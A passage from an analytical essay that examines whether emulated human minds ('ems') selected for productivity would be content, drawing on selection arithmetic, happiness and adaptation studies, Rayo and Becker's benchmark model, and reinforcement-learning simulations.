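If that holds generally, it supports Hanson's view. Employers who selected for results would have no reason to prefer the compulsive chemist and would tend to end up with the fascinated one. Temperament is another reason to expect this, since engaged workers tend to be less neurotic (engagement and neuroticism had a correlation of −0.36 in a meta-analysis) and Hanson expects the successful originals not to be neurotic.

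However, human studies usually measure how well people do their jobs, whereas an em's employer would care about output relative to the cost of running it. Someone who gives up her free time could be a bargain even if her work is no better per hour than anyone else's. Spurs would remove much of that advantage, because an employer could get any number of fresh hours from the fascinated chemist by copying her each morning after a good night's sleep, if she agreed.

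### Pleasant at the time, or only afterwards?

Flow takes up nearly all of a person's attention, which may leave little for noticing how she feels. Engeser and Baumann cite Nakamura and Csikszentmihalyi's view that people may not feel joy during flow but often feel it at the end, or when they look back. This delay hardly matters for a human, who will still be there to enjoy it, but a spur (a copy made for a short task) that ends with its task would miss any joy that comes afterwards.

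The evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes during absorption rather than afterwards. Engeser and Baumann found that flow and happiness at the same moment correlated at 0.31, after removing differences between people. *Lead yourself to the zone and be happy* (2025) also reports that people were happier than usual when they were more in flow than usual. The feeling may be quiet, since according to *The Flow Engine Framework*, people in flow report more happiness and satisfaction but are not necessarily more cheerful.

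Engeser and Baumann also tested whether flow at work predicted happiness at the next signal. They found no evidence that it did after controlling for earlier happiness and for flow at the later signal. The test could have missed a modest effect, because only 130 pairs of responses went from work to leisure. A diary study described in *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* did find a delayed link, though with energy and not happiness. It linked absorption and enjoyment to feeling more vigorous and less exhausted, but only after work.

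Flow is also hard to measure, because people have to stop what they are doing to answer a question about their mood. Bryson and MacKerron accepted answers up to an hour after the signal, and a person deep in a task may not notice the signal. The happiness that the researchers attribute to flow might be the pleasure of coming out of it. If so, a spur that works without interruption until it ends would never feel that pleasure, although it would also be spared worry and boredom while it worked.

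Spurs would also have little chance to look back on their work with satisfaction. As *Skiing and Thinking About It* explains, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues found that when people remember an experience, they give extra weight to the beginning, the end and the emotional peaks. A programmer who spends seven frustrating hours hunting for a bug, then finds it in the last ten minutes, may go home thinking she has had a great day. If an em gave the same search to a series of one-hour spurs, most of them would know only frustration, and the one that found the bug would end soon afterwards. The em would be pleased to have the bug fixed, but its pleasure would not improve the hours that the spurs had lived through.

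An employer could give each spur time to enjoy having finished, or let it retire instead of ending. Three extra minutes at the end of an hour-long task would add about 5% to the running cost. Under Hanson's argument, employers have a reason to pay for this only if it makes the spurs work better, or if ems refuse to make spurs without it.

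## How far would selecting the most productive raise contentment?

Even a weak correlation can matter when selection is extreme. If contentment and productivity correlate at 0.2, an employer who keeps the more productive half of an ordinary workforce gets workers barely more contented than average. Employers of ems could be much choosier, so the people they picked could be far more contented than average, provided the correlation still holds among people that productive.

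### How correlated selection works

A basketball coach who picks players only for height will also get players with large feet, because tall people tend to have them. Animal breeders know this effect well, and it sometimes gives them traits they don't want.

The size of the change depends on the correlation between the traits and on the selection intensity. Selection intensity is how far the chosen individuals are, on average, above the whole population in the trait the selector cares about. The usual unit is the standard deviation (SD), and someone one SD above average exceeds about 84% of people. The formula is

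expected shift in contentment = correlation × selection intensity.

With a correlation of 0.5, half of the advantage in productivity carries over to contentment. With a correlation of 0, none of it does.

The numbers below are illustrative and are not Hanson's. Suppose employers choose the 1,000 most productive of 8 billion people, and productivity follows a bell curve. Those 1,000 would be about 5.3 SD above average in productivity. Their contentment would depend on the correlation between productivity and contentment, as follows.

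| Correlation | Average contentment of those chosen | Share below the human average | Share more than 1 SD below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.6 SD | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | +0.8 SD | 21% | 3% |
| 0 | no change | 50% | 16% |
| −0.1 | −0.5 SD | 70% | 32% |

If the correlation between productivity and contentment were 0.3, the average selected worker would be more contented than about 95% of people. If it were 0.15, the figure would be about 79%, which is still a large gain.

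But a correlation of only −0.1 would leave most of the chosen workers less contented than the average human. A single workplace study could easily miss a correlation that small, since the samples in the meta-analysis by Judge and colleagues averaged fewer than 200 workers. Still, a negative correlation looks unlikely. According to Noba's *Optimal Levels of Happiness*, happiness typically correlates at 0.20 to 0.30 with good life outcomes, and almost never negatively.

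The size of the pool matters much less than the correlation. If only 10 million people volunteered to be scanned, the most productive 1,000 would still average 4.0 SD above the mean in productivity, and a correlation of 0.3 would put them 1.2 SD above the mean in contentment.

Breeders get a smaller change than the formula gives, because offspring inherit only part of what made their parents stand out. Twin studies commonly put the heritability of well-being at around 30 to 40%, so children of exceptionally cheerful people would be closer to average than their parents. Copying avoids this loss because an em starts with everything about the original's temperament that the brain stores, whether it came from genes, childhood or thirty years in the same job.

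### People, training and moments

Employers could select at several points, starting with whom they scan. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers. Later scans would be of young people, who are better able to learn. An employer can judge a 45-year-old surgeon by her record, but has to guess how good a student will become. If those guesses correlate at 0.5 with the student's eventual productivity, and are related to contentment only through productivity, the shift of 1.6 SD falls to 0.8 SD.

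A destructive scan would also put most people off. A reader who reviewed *The Age of Em* on the book site Hardcover suggested that the people scanned to make the first ems would probably be unusual in other ways. Some might be adventurous, and others might feel they had little to lose. The reader doubted that this would matter much once scanning no longer killed anyone.

After scanning someone, employers could train copies of that person differently and choose among them. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that ems would want workers to vary little in productivity but trainees to vary a lot. Variation among trainees is useful because an employer can copy only the best one. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes an extreme version of this method, in which an employer puts thousands or millions of copies of one em through different kinds of teaching,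 tests them all, and builds the next generation from those that did best.

Choosing among versions of one person probably affects contentment less than choosing the original does, because all the versions start with the same temperament. The best of 1,000 versions would be about 3.2 SD above the average version in productivity. If productivity and contentment had a correlation of 0.3, and contentment varied a fifth as much among versions of one person as among different people, choosing that version would raise contentment by only 0.2 SD on the human scale. Small gains could add up over many generations, but so could small losses if the harshest training happened to produce the best lawyers.

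The employer can also choose which moment of the trained worker's life to copy. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or about 190 snapshots in a 16-hour waking day. Shulman proposes using such snapshots to find the moment when an em is most productive. For each short task, the employer would copy the em from that moment, have the copy do the task, and then delete the copy.

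Shulman thinks this could multiply an em's productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, because human output varies so much with tiredness, distraction and boredom. If the task needed background knowledge, the employer could take a new snapshot once the em had learned it.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines an employer copying a surgeon the morning after she sleeps well. When a copy gets tired, it finishes its operation and the employer replaces it with a fresh copy from that morning. An employer could also copy a worker after a holiday, or send one em on holiday every day and make a thousand copies of it each morning to work for 24 hours. Each of those thousand copies would remember a life of almost constant holidays.

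Starting work rested and eager is probably more pleasant than starting in the middle of an average afternoon, so choosing when to copy a worker can improve a spur's mood, at least at first, without changing its temperament. Alexander's holidaymakers would presumably feel much worse by their twentieth hour. But he also quotes Hanson's figure that mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute without rest, or roughly 6% in an hour, which gives employers a reason to keep most spurs short.

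A worker's most productive moment can be unpleasant. A tax lawyer might work fastest on the night before a filing deadline, when she is frightened of missing it. If her employer stored her at that moment, every copy would start out frightened. Call-centre workers who reported more negative feelings made more calls, so employers who cared mainly about volume could end up choosing unpleasant moments. For work that depends on new ideas, employers would probably choose a happier moment, because there is evidence that good moods come before good ideas.

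### Does the correlation hold at the extreme?

Multiplying a correlation by 5.3 assumes that contentment keeps rising with productivity at the same rate, even among the most productive people. No ordinary survey can check this, because the chosen workers would be one in 8 million. The World Database of Happiness lists a survey of 118,519 people in 96 nations. If those people were a random sample of humanity, the chance that any of them was among the 1,000 most productive people alive would be about 1.5%.

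Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas used that survey, among other data, in *The optimum level of well-being* (2007) to ask whether people can be too happy. The happiest people had the best close relationships and did the most volunteer work, but slightly less happy people had the highest incomes and the most education. Among people whom researchers had followed since their teens, those who had been happier when young earned more later, up to about 8 on a ten-point scale, above which earnings fell.

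This is hard to reconcile with the larger shifts in the table. As an invented example, suppose the average person rates their life 6.5 out of 10, with a standard deviation (SD) of 2. A shift of 1.6 SD would put the average selected worker at 9.7, close to the top of the scale, where income is past its peak. A shift of 0.8 SD would put them at 8.1, near the rating associated with the highest earnings.

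However, Oishi and colleagues grouped people by happiness and compared their success, whereas Hanson needs to know how happy the most successful people are. Many people who rate their lives 10 may have loving families and undemanding jobs, which would lower the happiest group's average income without making anyone else less happy. The finding suggests that top producers are more likely to rate their lives 8 than 10, but 8 is still above average. Income is also an imperfect measure of productivity, since it depends partly on how hard people bargain and which careers they choose.

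A more serious problem is that a rare type of person can make up most of the top performers while barely changing the overall correlation between contentment and productivity. Suppose 1% of people work compulsively, and on average they are 1 SD more productive and 2 SD less contented than everyone else. Within each group, contentment and productivity correlate at 0.3. The compulsive workers would lower the correlation across the whole population only to about 0.27, so their effect would be hard to detect in a workplace study. Yet they would make up around 60% of the top 1,000. The chosen workers would be only about 0.3 SD more contented than the average human, rather than 1.6 SD.

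There may be no such group. The Japanese study found no relation between workaholism and later job performance, and a rare type of exceptionally cheerful and energetic person would have the opposite effect. But the example shows why even a precise correlation among ordinary workers can't show how contented the top 1,000 would be.

The best substitute would be direct evidence about today's top performers. In an exchange on Econlib, Hanson said the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people in the world, but he was discussing what drives them to work, which tells us little about whether they are happy by temperament.

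Hanson is more cautious about happiness on his blog, Overcoming Bias. There he distinguishes happiness, which is about how things are going now, from meaning, which is about one's life as a whole. He quotes the revised edition of his book, which says that people with higher wages tend to have more of both, and that a sense of purpose seems to raise wages. But he also says that people with more struggles and stress find more meaning and are less happy. His "weak guess" is that productivity predicts meaning better than happiness. He infers that ems would have more struggles and would less often have their desires satisfied.

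If productivity correlated at 0.3 with meaning but only 0.1 with happiness, the top 1,000 would be 1.6 SD above average in meaning and 0.5 SD above average in happiness. They might well judge their lives worth living, as Hanson predicts, but their working hours would be only a little more pleasant than an average person's.

### What a copy would lose

Copies would lose whatever part of the correlation comes from high pay and admiration. If that part were half of a 0.3 correlation, selection would raise contentment by 0.8 SD instead of 1.6.

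Even this may be optimistic for the first copies. Hanson compares ems with billionaires and heads of state, but the scan of a billionaire would wake up remembering being one. On a subsistence wage, it might miss being rich in a way that someone who had never been rich would not. It might also miss being the most impressive person in most rooms. Young originals would have less to lose, which is one reason Hanson's later scans could produce happier workers than the first ones.

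Luck would also matter, because there would be so few originals. The Hardcover reviewer argued that if copies of only several hundred people filled the world, their individual quirks would matter more than overall trends. Whether that holds for average contentment depends on how evenly the work is spread among clans. If 1,000 clans shared the work equally, chance would probably move the average by less than 0.1 SD. If ten clans did nearly all of it, chance could easily move the average by 0.6 SD in either direction, so an expected shift of 0.8 SD might turn out to be 0.2 or 1.4 SD.

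Some other quirks would not average out even with 1,000 clans. If a trillion ems were divided equally among them, each clan would have a billion copies of one person. A programmer who felt lonely whenever she worked at night would have a billion copies who felt the same, though her clan would have plenty of evidence of the problem.

### Which traits would employers choose?

One can check whether each trait that makes people productive also makes them contented, instead of using a single correlation. Hanson expects ems to be smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable and not neurotic. He also expects them to be married, religious and at their best in the morning.

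Several of these traits are associated with happiness. *Drivers of Subjective Well-Being Under Different Economic Scenarios* describes an early review that linked happiness to factors including extraversion, optimism, carefreeness, religiosity, self-esteem and work morale. Extraversion and religiosity are also on Hanson's list, and carefreeness is close to the opposite of neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset.

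The evidence that these traits raise productivity is uneven. Cubel, Nuevo-Chiquero and colleagues (2016), in *Do personality traits affect productivity?*, had people do a laboratory task that took real effort, and found that more conscientious people did better and more neurotic people did worse. Such a task measures productivity more directly than pay does, since pay can also reflect whether the boss likes the worker. Conscientiousness and neuroticism are the traits that matter most to Hanson's case, because employers who avoided neurotic workers would avoid many unhappy ones.

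The formula also gives a rough idea of how far each trait would shift. Judge and colleagues quote a correlation of 0.23 between conscientiousness and job performance, so the top 1,000 would be about 1.2 SD more conscientious than average. If conscientiousness had a plausible correlation of 0.2 with contentment, and affected it in no other way, this would raise their contentment by about 0.25 SD. Lower neuroticism might add a similar amount. A few such traits together could raise contentment by between 0.5 and 1 SD, as long as they don't overlap too much.

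Extraversion is harder to predict because its value depends on the economy. Ramin Izadi's *Evolving Returns to Personality*, a Finnish study described by the VATT Institute for Economic Research, found that employers have come to value it more since the early 2000s. For men in particular, it now improves the chances of success much more than it did. Ems might need it more if they worked in close teams than if they mostly worked alone on hour-long tasks.

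Agreeableness doesn't seem to raise people's pay, according to *Personality Traits Affect What You Earn* (Gensowski, 2018). Agreeable people may do equally good work but ask for less money. Employers might choose them for that reason, even if they were no better at the job.

### Caplan's robot-like workers

Caplan takes this reasoning much further, predicting that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people. On Econlib, he concludes that an em's love life or religion would hardly be worth discussing. To support his prediction, he points out in another Econlib post that slave owners had to spend resources frightening rebellious slaves into obedience, and sometimes sent them to "breakers" to make them docile. An em's owner could avoid this expense by copying someone already docile.

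Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he said he had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and had never seen anyone claim that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan for citations. In *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, he noted that Caplan had given no specific support, only a pointer to research on the economics of slavery.

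The answer depends largely on whether Caplan or Hanson is right. Caplan checked a selection of claims from Hanson's book and judged 80% of them wrong. Hanson counted 12 real disagreements among 19 usable claims, and attributed half of those disagreements to Caplan's view of ems as robot-like.

Hanson has the better evidence about productivity, at least for work that needs initiative. But his evidence comes from an economy in which even the best workers can quit, so employers put up with a difficult genius if they can't find an agreeable one. Employers with a million people to choose from might find someone almost as brilliant and far more obedient. Owners who didn't need an em's consent would have even more reason to choose that person. Caplan expects many ems to be slaves at first, because most humans wouldn't regard them as people and the law would reflect that view. Hanson objects that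 the first scans would kill the people scanned, so unless they were forced, they would agree only if they expected good treatment.

Even if Caplan is right about docility, the workers wouldn't necessarily be unhappy. A docile person may be easy-going and want little, and an early review described in *Drivers of Subjective Well-Being* lists modest aspirations among the things that go with happiness. Another may obey out of fear of conflict. Caplan's argument about cost favours the easy-going person, since nobody needs to keep frightening her. He still thinks ems' lives would be "hard, if not hellish" if they are conscious at all, but that is because of how he expects owners to treat them.

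Selecting for docility as well would weaken the selection for productivity. If employers gave docility and productivity equal weight, and the two were unrelated, the chosen workers would be about 3.8 SD above average in each. With a correlation of 0.3 between contentment and productivity, contentment would then rise by 1.1 SD, instead of 1.6 SD when selecting for productivity alone. The selection for docility could raise or lower that 1.1 SD, depending on how docility is related to contentment.

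Employers would also want ems that accept deletion. Shulman argues that ems willing to be deleted could outcompete those that are not, because short-lived copies are so useful and wages so close to subsistence. Many people might accept deletion on philosophical grounds. In a 2009 survey that he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and an identical one is built elsewhere. Someone who holds that view can love her life and still let a copy end, because she thinks she will carry on as another copy. But someone who doesn't much mind whether she goes on living might also accept deletion, so selecting for acceptance wouldn't distinguish between the two.

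## Do people adapt to poverty, and does adaptation serve productivity?

Selection would determine an em's starting temperament, but its contentment would also depend on how it lives. Living on a subsistence wage might not matter much because of hedonic adaptation, the tendency of mood or life satisfaction to drift back towards its earlier level after circumstances change. If people get used to almost anything, ems would get used to being poor, but also to their beautiful virtual surroundings.

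### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for adaptation comes from a very small study. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took significantly less pleasure in a series of everyday events. Brickman and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that winners would get used to the new pleasures that money buys (habituation) and that ordinary pleasures would seem dull beside the thrill of winning (contrast).

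The study had only 22 people in each group, so if winning had made people happier by 0.3 standard deviations, it would have had only about a one in six chance of detecting the difference. Nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won, so the two groups may also have differed from the start.

Panel studies largely avoid both problems by interviewing thousands of people year after year. In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) tested adaptation experimentally among slum dwellers and reviewed earlier studies. British lottery winners kept some of their gains in mental health and life satisfaction. Marriage had large and lasting effects in several rich countries. Germans who moved to a better home were still more satisfied with their housing five years later, but no more satisfied with their lives. Other researchers have followed people through disability,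 major illness and divorce. Galiani and colleagues conclude that, with a few exceptions, people recover at least partly.

Unemployment is one of the exceptions. People who have been out of work for a long time are about as dissatisfied as those who lost their jobs recently. Adaptation theory also can't explain couples who live together happily for 50 years or more, according to a chapter critical of the theory (Replication Index, 2026).

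### Does poverty stop hurting?

Two studies of income suggest that people might adapt to poverty. In German panel data, people adapted completely to changes in income within four years. In British data, people who got a pay rise without changing jobs adapted within one year. But few of the income changes in the German study put anyone in poverty, so it provides little evidence about whether people get used to being poor.

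Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, studied poverty directly, using data from the same German survey on almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 each year, and the average was close to 7. Clark and colleagues counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. They compared each person's ratings in poor years with that person's ratings in other years, so the result can't be due to gloomy people being more likely to be poor.

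Poverty lowered life satisfaction, and deeper poverty lowered it more:

fall in life satisfaction = 0.138 + 0.429 × shortfall,

where the shortfall is the fraction by which a person's income falls below the poverty line. Someone just under the line loses about 0.14 points. Someone with half that income loses 0.138 + 0.429 × 0.5 ≈ 0.35 points, which is about as much as people lose when they separate from a spouse.

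To test for adaptation, Clark and colleagues took 8,115 first spells of poverty and grouped the ratings by how long the person had been poor. The loss stayed between about 0.2 and 0.3 points from the first year to the fifth, whereas it should have shrunk if people adapted. Women recovered somewhat after five years, but the recovery came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor, some of whom may have been recovering from the death of a husband.

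The result held up in several checks. Controlling for the depth of poverty, which might have increased over time and hidden adaptation, made no difference. Unemployment did not explain the result either, because fewer than 10% of the spells began with a job loss, and people in those spells recovered more than others. It is harder to rule out that the people who would have adapted best also escaped poverty soonest. Clark and colleagues found the same flat pattern after dropping the shorter spells, but nobody can observe how the people who escaped would have felt if they had stayed poor. Galiani and colleagues also caution that something else that changes over time, such as a person's effort, could affect both income and satisfaction.

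The loss is lasting but not large. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, a loss of 0.25 is about 0.13 SD. Selection for productive traits such as conscientiousness and low neuroticism might plausibly add 0.5 SD or more, so the loss would cancel only a small part of the gain. Poor Germans also rate their lives well above the middle of the scale. These findings give some support to Hanson's modest claim that poverty and constant work don't spoil a life.

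Poor Germans live among people with more money, whereas most ems would live among others just as poor. That difference favours Hanson, and surveys in poor communities are a better guide to the ems' situation. But few Germans below the poverty line go hungry, so much of their dissatisfaction probably comes from something other than hunger, such as worry about the next bill. An em wouldn't need to eat, but it would have to pay for its hardware, so it could have the same worry.

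### Do poor people get used to comfort?

The experiment by Galiani and colleagues tested whether people adapt to an improvement in their living conditions. A Latin American charity called TECHO provides basic prefabricated houses to very poor families in slums, who typically live in homes with dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic. A TECHO house measures three metres by six, with insulated pinewood or aluminium walls, a tin roof and a raised floor that keeps out damp and floodwater. It has no bathroom, kitchen or running water. It costs less than $1,000, and the family pays 10% of that.

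The charity TECHO couldn't afford a house for every family, so it chose families by lottery in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. Later differences between the families who won and those who lost should therefore be due to the house. TECHO built the houses in two phases, but the researchers surveyed all the families in each country at the same time, when some had lived in their new house for about 16 months and others for about 24.

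After 16 months, the families with new houses were substantially more satisfied than the families without. Among those who had lived in their houses for eight months longer, the gain was 60% smaller. The lottery did not decide which phase a family was in, so the earlier and later groups might differ in other ways, but the gain faded for satisfaction with life as well as for satisfaction with the house. Some psychologists had suggested that people don't adapt to changes in basic needs. Shelter is one of the most basic needs, so the experiment counts against a strong version of that idea.

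Galiani and colleagues forecast that the whole gain would disappear after 28 months, but this depends on the shape of the decline. A straight line through the two averages would reach zero after about 29 months. If the gain instead shrank by the same proportion each month, about a quarter of the 16-month gain would remain at month 28.

Satisfaction can also fall for two reasons. The family may enjoy the dry floor less than they did, or they may enjoy it just as much but have raised their standard for a good house. Only the first would change how an em's hours feel, and it is hard to tell from a satisfaction survey which has happened.

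Together, the German and Latin American results suggest that ems might get used to comfort but not to poverty. This pattern may not hold generally, since the two studies come from very different places and lottery winners in Britain did keep some of their gains. One possible explanation is that a house stays the same from day to day, while poverty keeps causing new problems. If so, how well an em adapted to living on a 10% margin would depend partly on whether it had a settled routine or a new crisis every month.

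### Why happiness might follow a moving benchmark

Rayo and Becker (2007) argue in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* that happiness is a better guide to action when it adapts, which would explain why evolution produced creatures who can't go on enjoying what they have. They treat natural selection as an employer designing a bonus scheme. The employer wants output (fruit, say), the worker chooses how to get it, and the only reward available is a feeling.

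Their argument depends on two limits on the brain. Happiness can't go above some maximum or below some minimum, and a person can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Without those limits, any feeling that rose with output would lead people to the best choice, however rich or poor they were.

Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10 and people can't notice a difference of less than 1. A forager gathers between 0 and 50 kilograms of fruit, depending on the season. If her happiness rises evenly over that whole range, each extra kilogram adds 0.2. A tree that yields 2 kilograms more than another adds only 0.4, so she can't tell which is better. But if she can gather between 10 and 20 kilograms this season, and her happiness rises from 0 to 10 over just that range, the better tree adds 2 points and she notices. When the season changes, the range has to shift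 with it.

Rayo and Becker show that the best scheme, in the limit where people miss only the very smallest differences, is a single step. The person feels as good as possible if her output reaches a benchmark and as bad as possible if it doesn't. The benchmark is the output she should expect if she chooses well, given everything that helps to predict it. In the simplest example in their 2005 draft, her luck carries over from day to day, so the best predictor of today's output is yesterday's:

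benchmark today = output yesterday.

If the weather affects everyone, her neighbours' output is also informative, and the benchmark becomes

benchmark today = output yesterday + change in neighbours' average output since yesterday.

The table follows one forager for six days, in invented numbers of kilograms.

| Day | Her output | Neighbours' average | Benchmark from her own past | Feels good? | Benchmark with neighbours | Feels good? |
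|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 26 | 20 | 20 | yes | 20 | yes |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 26 | no | 26 | no |
| 4 | 28 | 26 | 25 | yes | 31 | no |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 28 | no | 12 | yes |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 14 | yes | 14 | yes |

If she compares her harvest only with her own past harvests, she feels worse on day 3, with 25 kilograms, than on day 6, with 15. If she also compares it with her neighbours' harvests, she feels bad on day 4 despite her best harvest, because everyone else improved more. On day 5 she brings home half as much but feels good, because everyone else did even worse. This fits Hanson's view that poverty would hurt ems less because they would share it.

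But the model counts against his claim that productive people are happier. When the benchmark works properly, happiness varies only with luck, so average happiness is the same at every level of output. A forager who always gathers twice as much as her sister also has a benchmark twice as high. Selecting for productivity would then have no effect on mood.

The model in this pure form can't be right about people today. Productive workers are somewhat more contented than others, and Germans who become poor don't return to their old level of satisfaction. Rayo and Becker designed the model to explain habituation and envy, not to measure how complete they are. The model still helps show why a mind might work better if its satisfactions were brief.

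It also suggests which workers an employer might favour. Suppose a forager's happiness depends on beating a benchmark set by what she actually produced in the past. If she understands this, she can take it easy today and enjoy beating a low benchmark tomorrow. She can't do that if the benchmark is what she could have produced. An employer would get more work out of someone with this second kind of benchmark, who may be no happier for it.

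### Do dissatisfied agents learn faster?

Rayo and Becker assume that the person already knows what each choice is likely to yield. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether expectations and comparisons also help someone who has to find out. They ran simulations in reinforcement learning, where a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The researchers scored each agent by the reward it collected from the task, but let it learn from a different number:

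felt reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − expected reward) + w₃ × (r − aspiration).

Here r is the reward from the task, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. The agent updates its expected reward as it learns from experience. The aspiration is a standard the researchers chose.

In the first tasks, the agent moved around a grid of 49 squares with walls and a few harmful squares, looking for one that contained food. Reaching the food was worth 1 point, and an ordinary square was worth nothing. The table shows the average total reward for the best version of each of three kinds of agent.

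| Task | Learns from task reward only | Learns from comparison with an aspiration | Learns from expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food once it finds it | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after each find | 383 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes empty squares unpleasant. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 on an empty square, so it learns to avoid that square and tries one it hasn't visited. An agent that learns only from the task gets 0 on every empty square and wanders at random. Comparison also helps when the food moves. The dissatisfied agent was getting only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 at the old location, so a few visits without food drive it away, while the other agent has learned to value the location so highly that it stays long after the food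 has gone.

If the felt reward stands for happiness, the agents that did best were usually somewhat unhappy. Agents did badly if their aspirations were very low, which left them pleased with empty squares, or very high, which left them miserable. On a larger grid where food was harder to reach, agents that relied on comparison alone began to take needlessly long routes to the food, apparently because reaching it sent them back to places they had come to dislike.

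In another set of tasks, the agent chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain payoffs. When the payoffs drifted constantly, the best agent had an aspiration that kept rising. It collected about 7% more than the agent without comparisons, but its felt reward fell over time. When all ten options were almost equally good, comparison didn't improve the score and still lowered the felt reward.

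Dubey and colleagues are cautious about applying this to people, with good reason. The felt reward is a signal for learning, which may be closer to wanting something than to enjoying it. It's unclear that 0.05 in one agent means less happiness than 1 in another, since both lead the agent to stay where it is. Agents can also be made to explore without dissatisfaction. In a version of the ten-option task with fixed payoffs, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often beat every agent that used comparisons. A curious person might explore as much as a dissatisfied one and be happier.

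### Would employers select for striving?

The simulations suggest that dissatisfaction is most useful while a worker is learning, or when the work keeps changing. If employers copy only the best of many trainees, and the one who is never pleased with her last result learns fastest, the copies would inherit her temperament along with her skills. Most of them might then do routine tasks they already have the skills for. They would still be dissatisfied but would gain nothing from it, rather like the agent choosing among ten equally good options.

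It isn't clear that the best human learners are driven by dissatisfaction. Earnings peak just below the top of the happiness scale, which fits the idea that some dissatisfaction is useful, but the Japanese results on engaged and compulsive workers count against it.

Adaptation would also mean that a case for happy ems has to rest mostly on Hanson's arguments about their temperament, and only a little on his arguments about their surroundings. If the pleasure of comfort fades at anything like the rate in the slum experiment, spectacular surroundings would do little for a worker who has spent decades in them. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 28 months in about 20 hours of clock time. Temperament is different, because people drift back towards their own usual level of happiness, and a cheerful person's usual level is high.

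### Copies with no time to adapt

Workers can adapt to poverty only if they live long enough to get used to it. A spur, a copy made for one short task, would inherit its maker's benchmark, and the task might end before that benchmark could change.

A hypothetical lawyer was earning 300 a day when her brain was scanned, and her copies earn 100. If her benchmark is what she earned the day before, as in Rayo and Becker's simplest example, a copy that works for a year is disappointed only on the first day, because from the second day it compares 100 with 100. If the employer instead starts a fresh copy from the original scan every morning and ends it every night, each copy compares 100 with 300. The employer still gets a year of work, but with 365 days of disappointment instead of one.

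The one-day copies might not feel a pay cut if they compare themselves with others. If everyone's pay fell from 300 to 100, and a copy knows this when it wakes, its benchmark becomes 300 + (100 − 300) = 100. The comparison would help less if the copy missed something other than pay, such as a house by the sea. Copying workers fresh from a holiday might also backfire because of the contrast. An hour of checking contracts could seem especially dull after a week of sailing, much as everyday events seemed to please the lottery winners less. The evidence for such contrast is weak, though, and yearly surveys can't show how people feel in the first hour of a new life.

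The same trick works in reverse. An em could spend a month in a bare room, save a copy of itself, and have every spur start work from that copy in a beautiful garden. Each spur would find the garden new, so one month of dullness could make thousands of working hours more pleasant.

Spurs also inherit whatever the em has already got used to. If the em works for a few weeks under the conditions its spurs will face, the spurs will start out accustomed to them. The one experience it can't rehearse this way is being the copy that stops at the end of the hour. When a spur ends without passing on its memories, nobody remembers having been that spur, so each new one goes through this for the first time.

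## Were people in subsistence societies content?

Some readers are horrified by the idea of trillions of emulated workers living on subsistence wages. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that poor lives usually contain plenty of joy and satisfaction, even if less than rich ones, and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. He made the same case earlier in "Poor Folks Do Smile". Because abstract words leave many people unmoved, he also recommended a documentary about Haiti, which he hadn't yet seen.

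A film can show poor Haitians laughing and playing, but not how often they do. Hanson's better evidence is a ranking whose five happiest nations are Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico. He adds that even in poor nations, far more people call themselves happy than unhappy. Poor countries rank near the bottom in other surveys, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions.

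### How people in poor countries rate their lives

In the Gallup World Poll, people place themselves on an imaginary ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The *World Happiness Report* publishes the national averages. In its 2022 edition, no country with annual output per person below $4,500 averaged above 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

The wording of the ladder question may push poor people's answers down. Someone who farms a small plot in Malawi may know from her phone how people live in Johannesburg, and may put herself on the fourth step even if she usually enjoys her day. The World Values Survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, without mentioning the best life they could have. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) compared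 the latest round of that survey with Gallup's results. The same countries scored 1.0 points higher on average in the World Values Survey, where their scores had no significant relationship with income.

Both questions ask people to judge their lives, so neither measures mood. Gallup also asks how people felt the previous day. *Wealth and Happiness Across the World* (Diener, Ng and colleagues, 2010) found that income predicted people's place on the ladder much better than it predicted their positive feelings. Those feelings were more closely associated with things like having people to count on and feeling respected. Gallup's low ratings are therefore weaker evidence against Hanson if his claim is about the daily feelings of poor people than if it is about how they judge their lives.

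### Communities with little money

National averages mix farmers with office workers and city slums with remote villages. Galbraith and colleagues instead interviewed 2,966 people in poor communities that depend heavily on nature for their living, at 19 sites in 18 countries. On average, people rated their satisfaction with their lives at 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, although most sites had an estimated money income of less than $1,000 per person a year.

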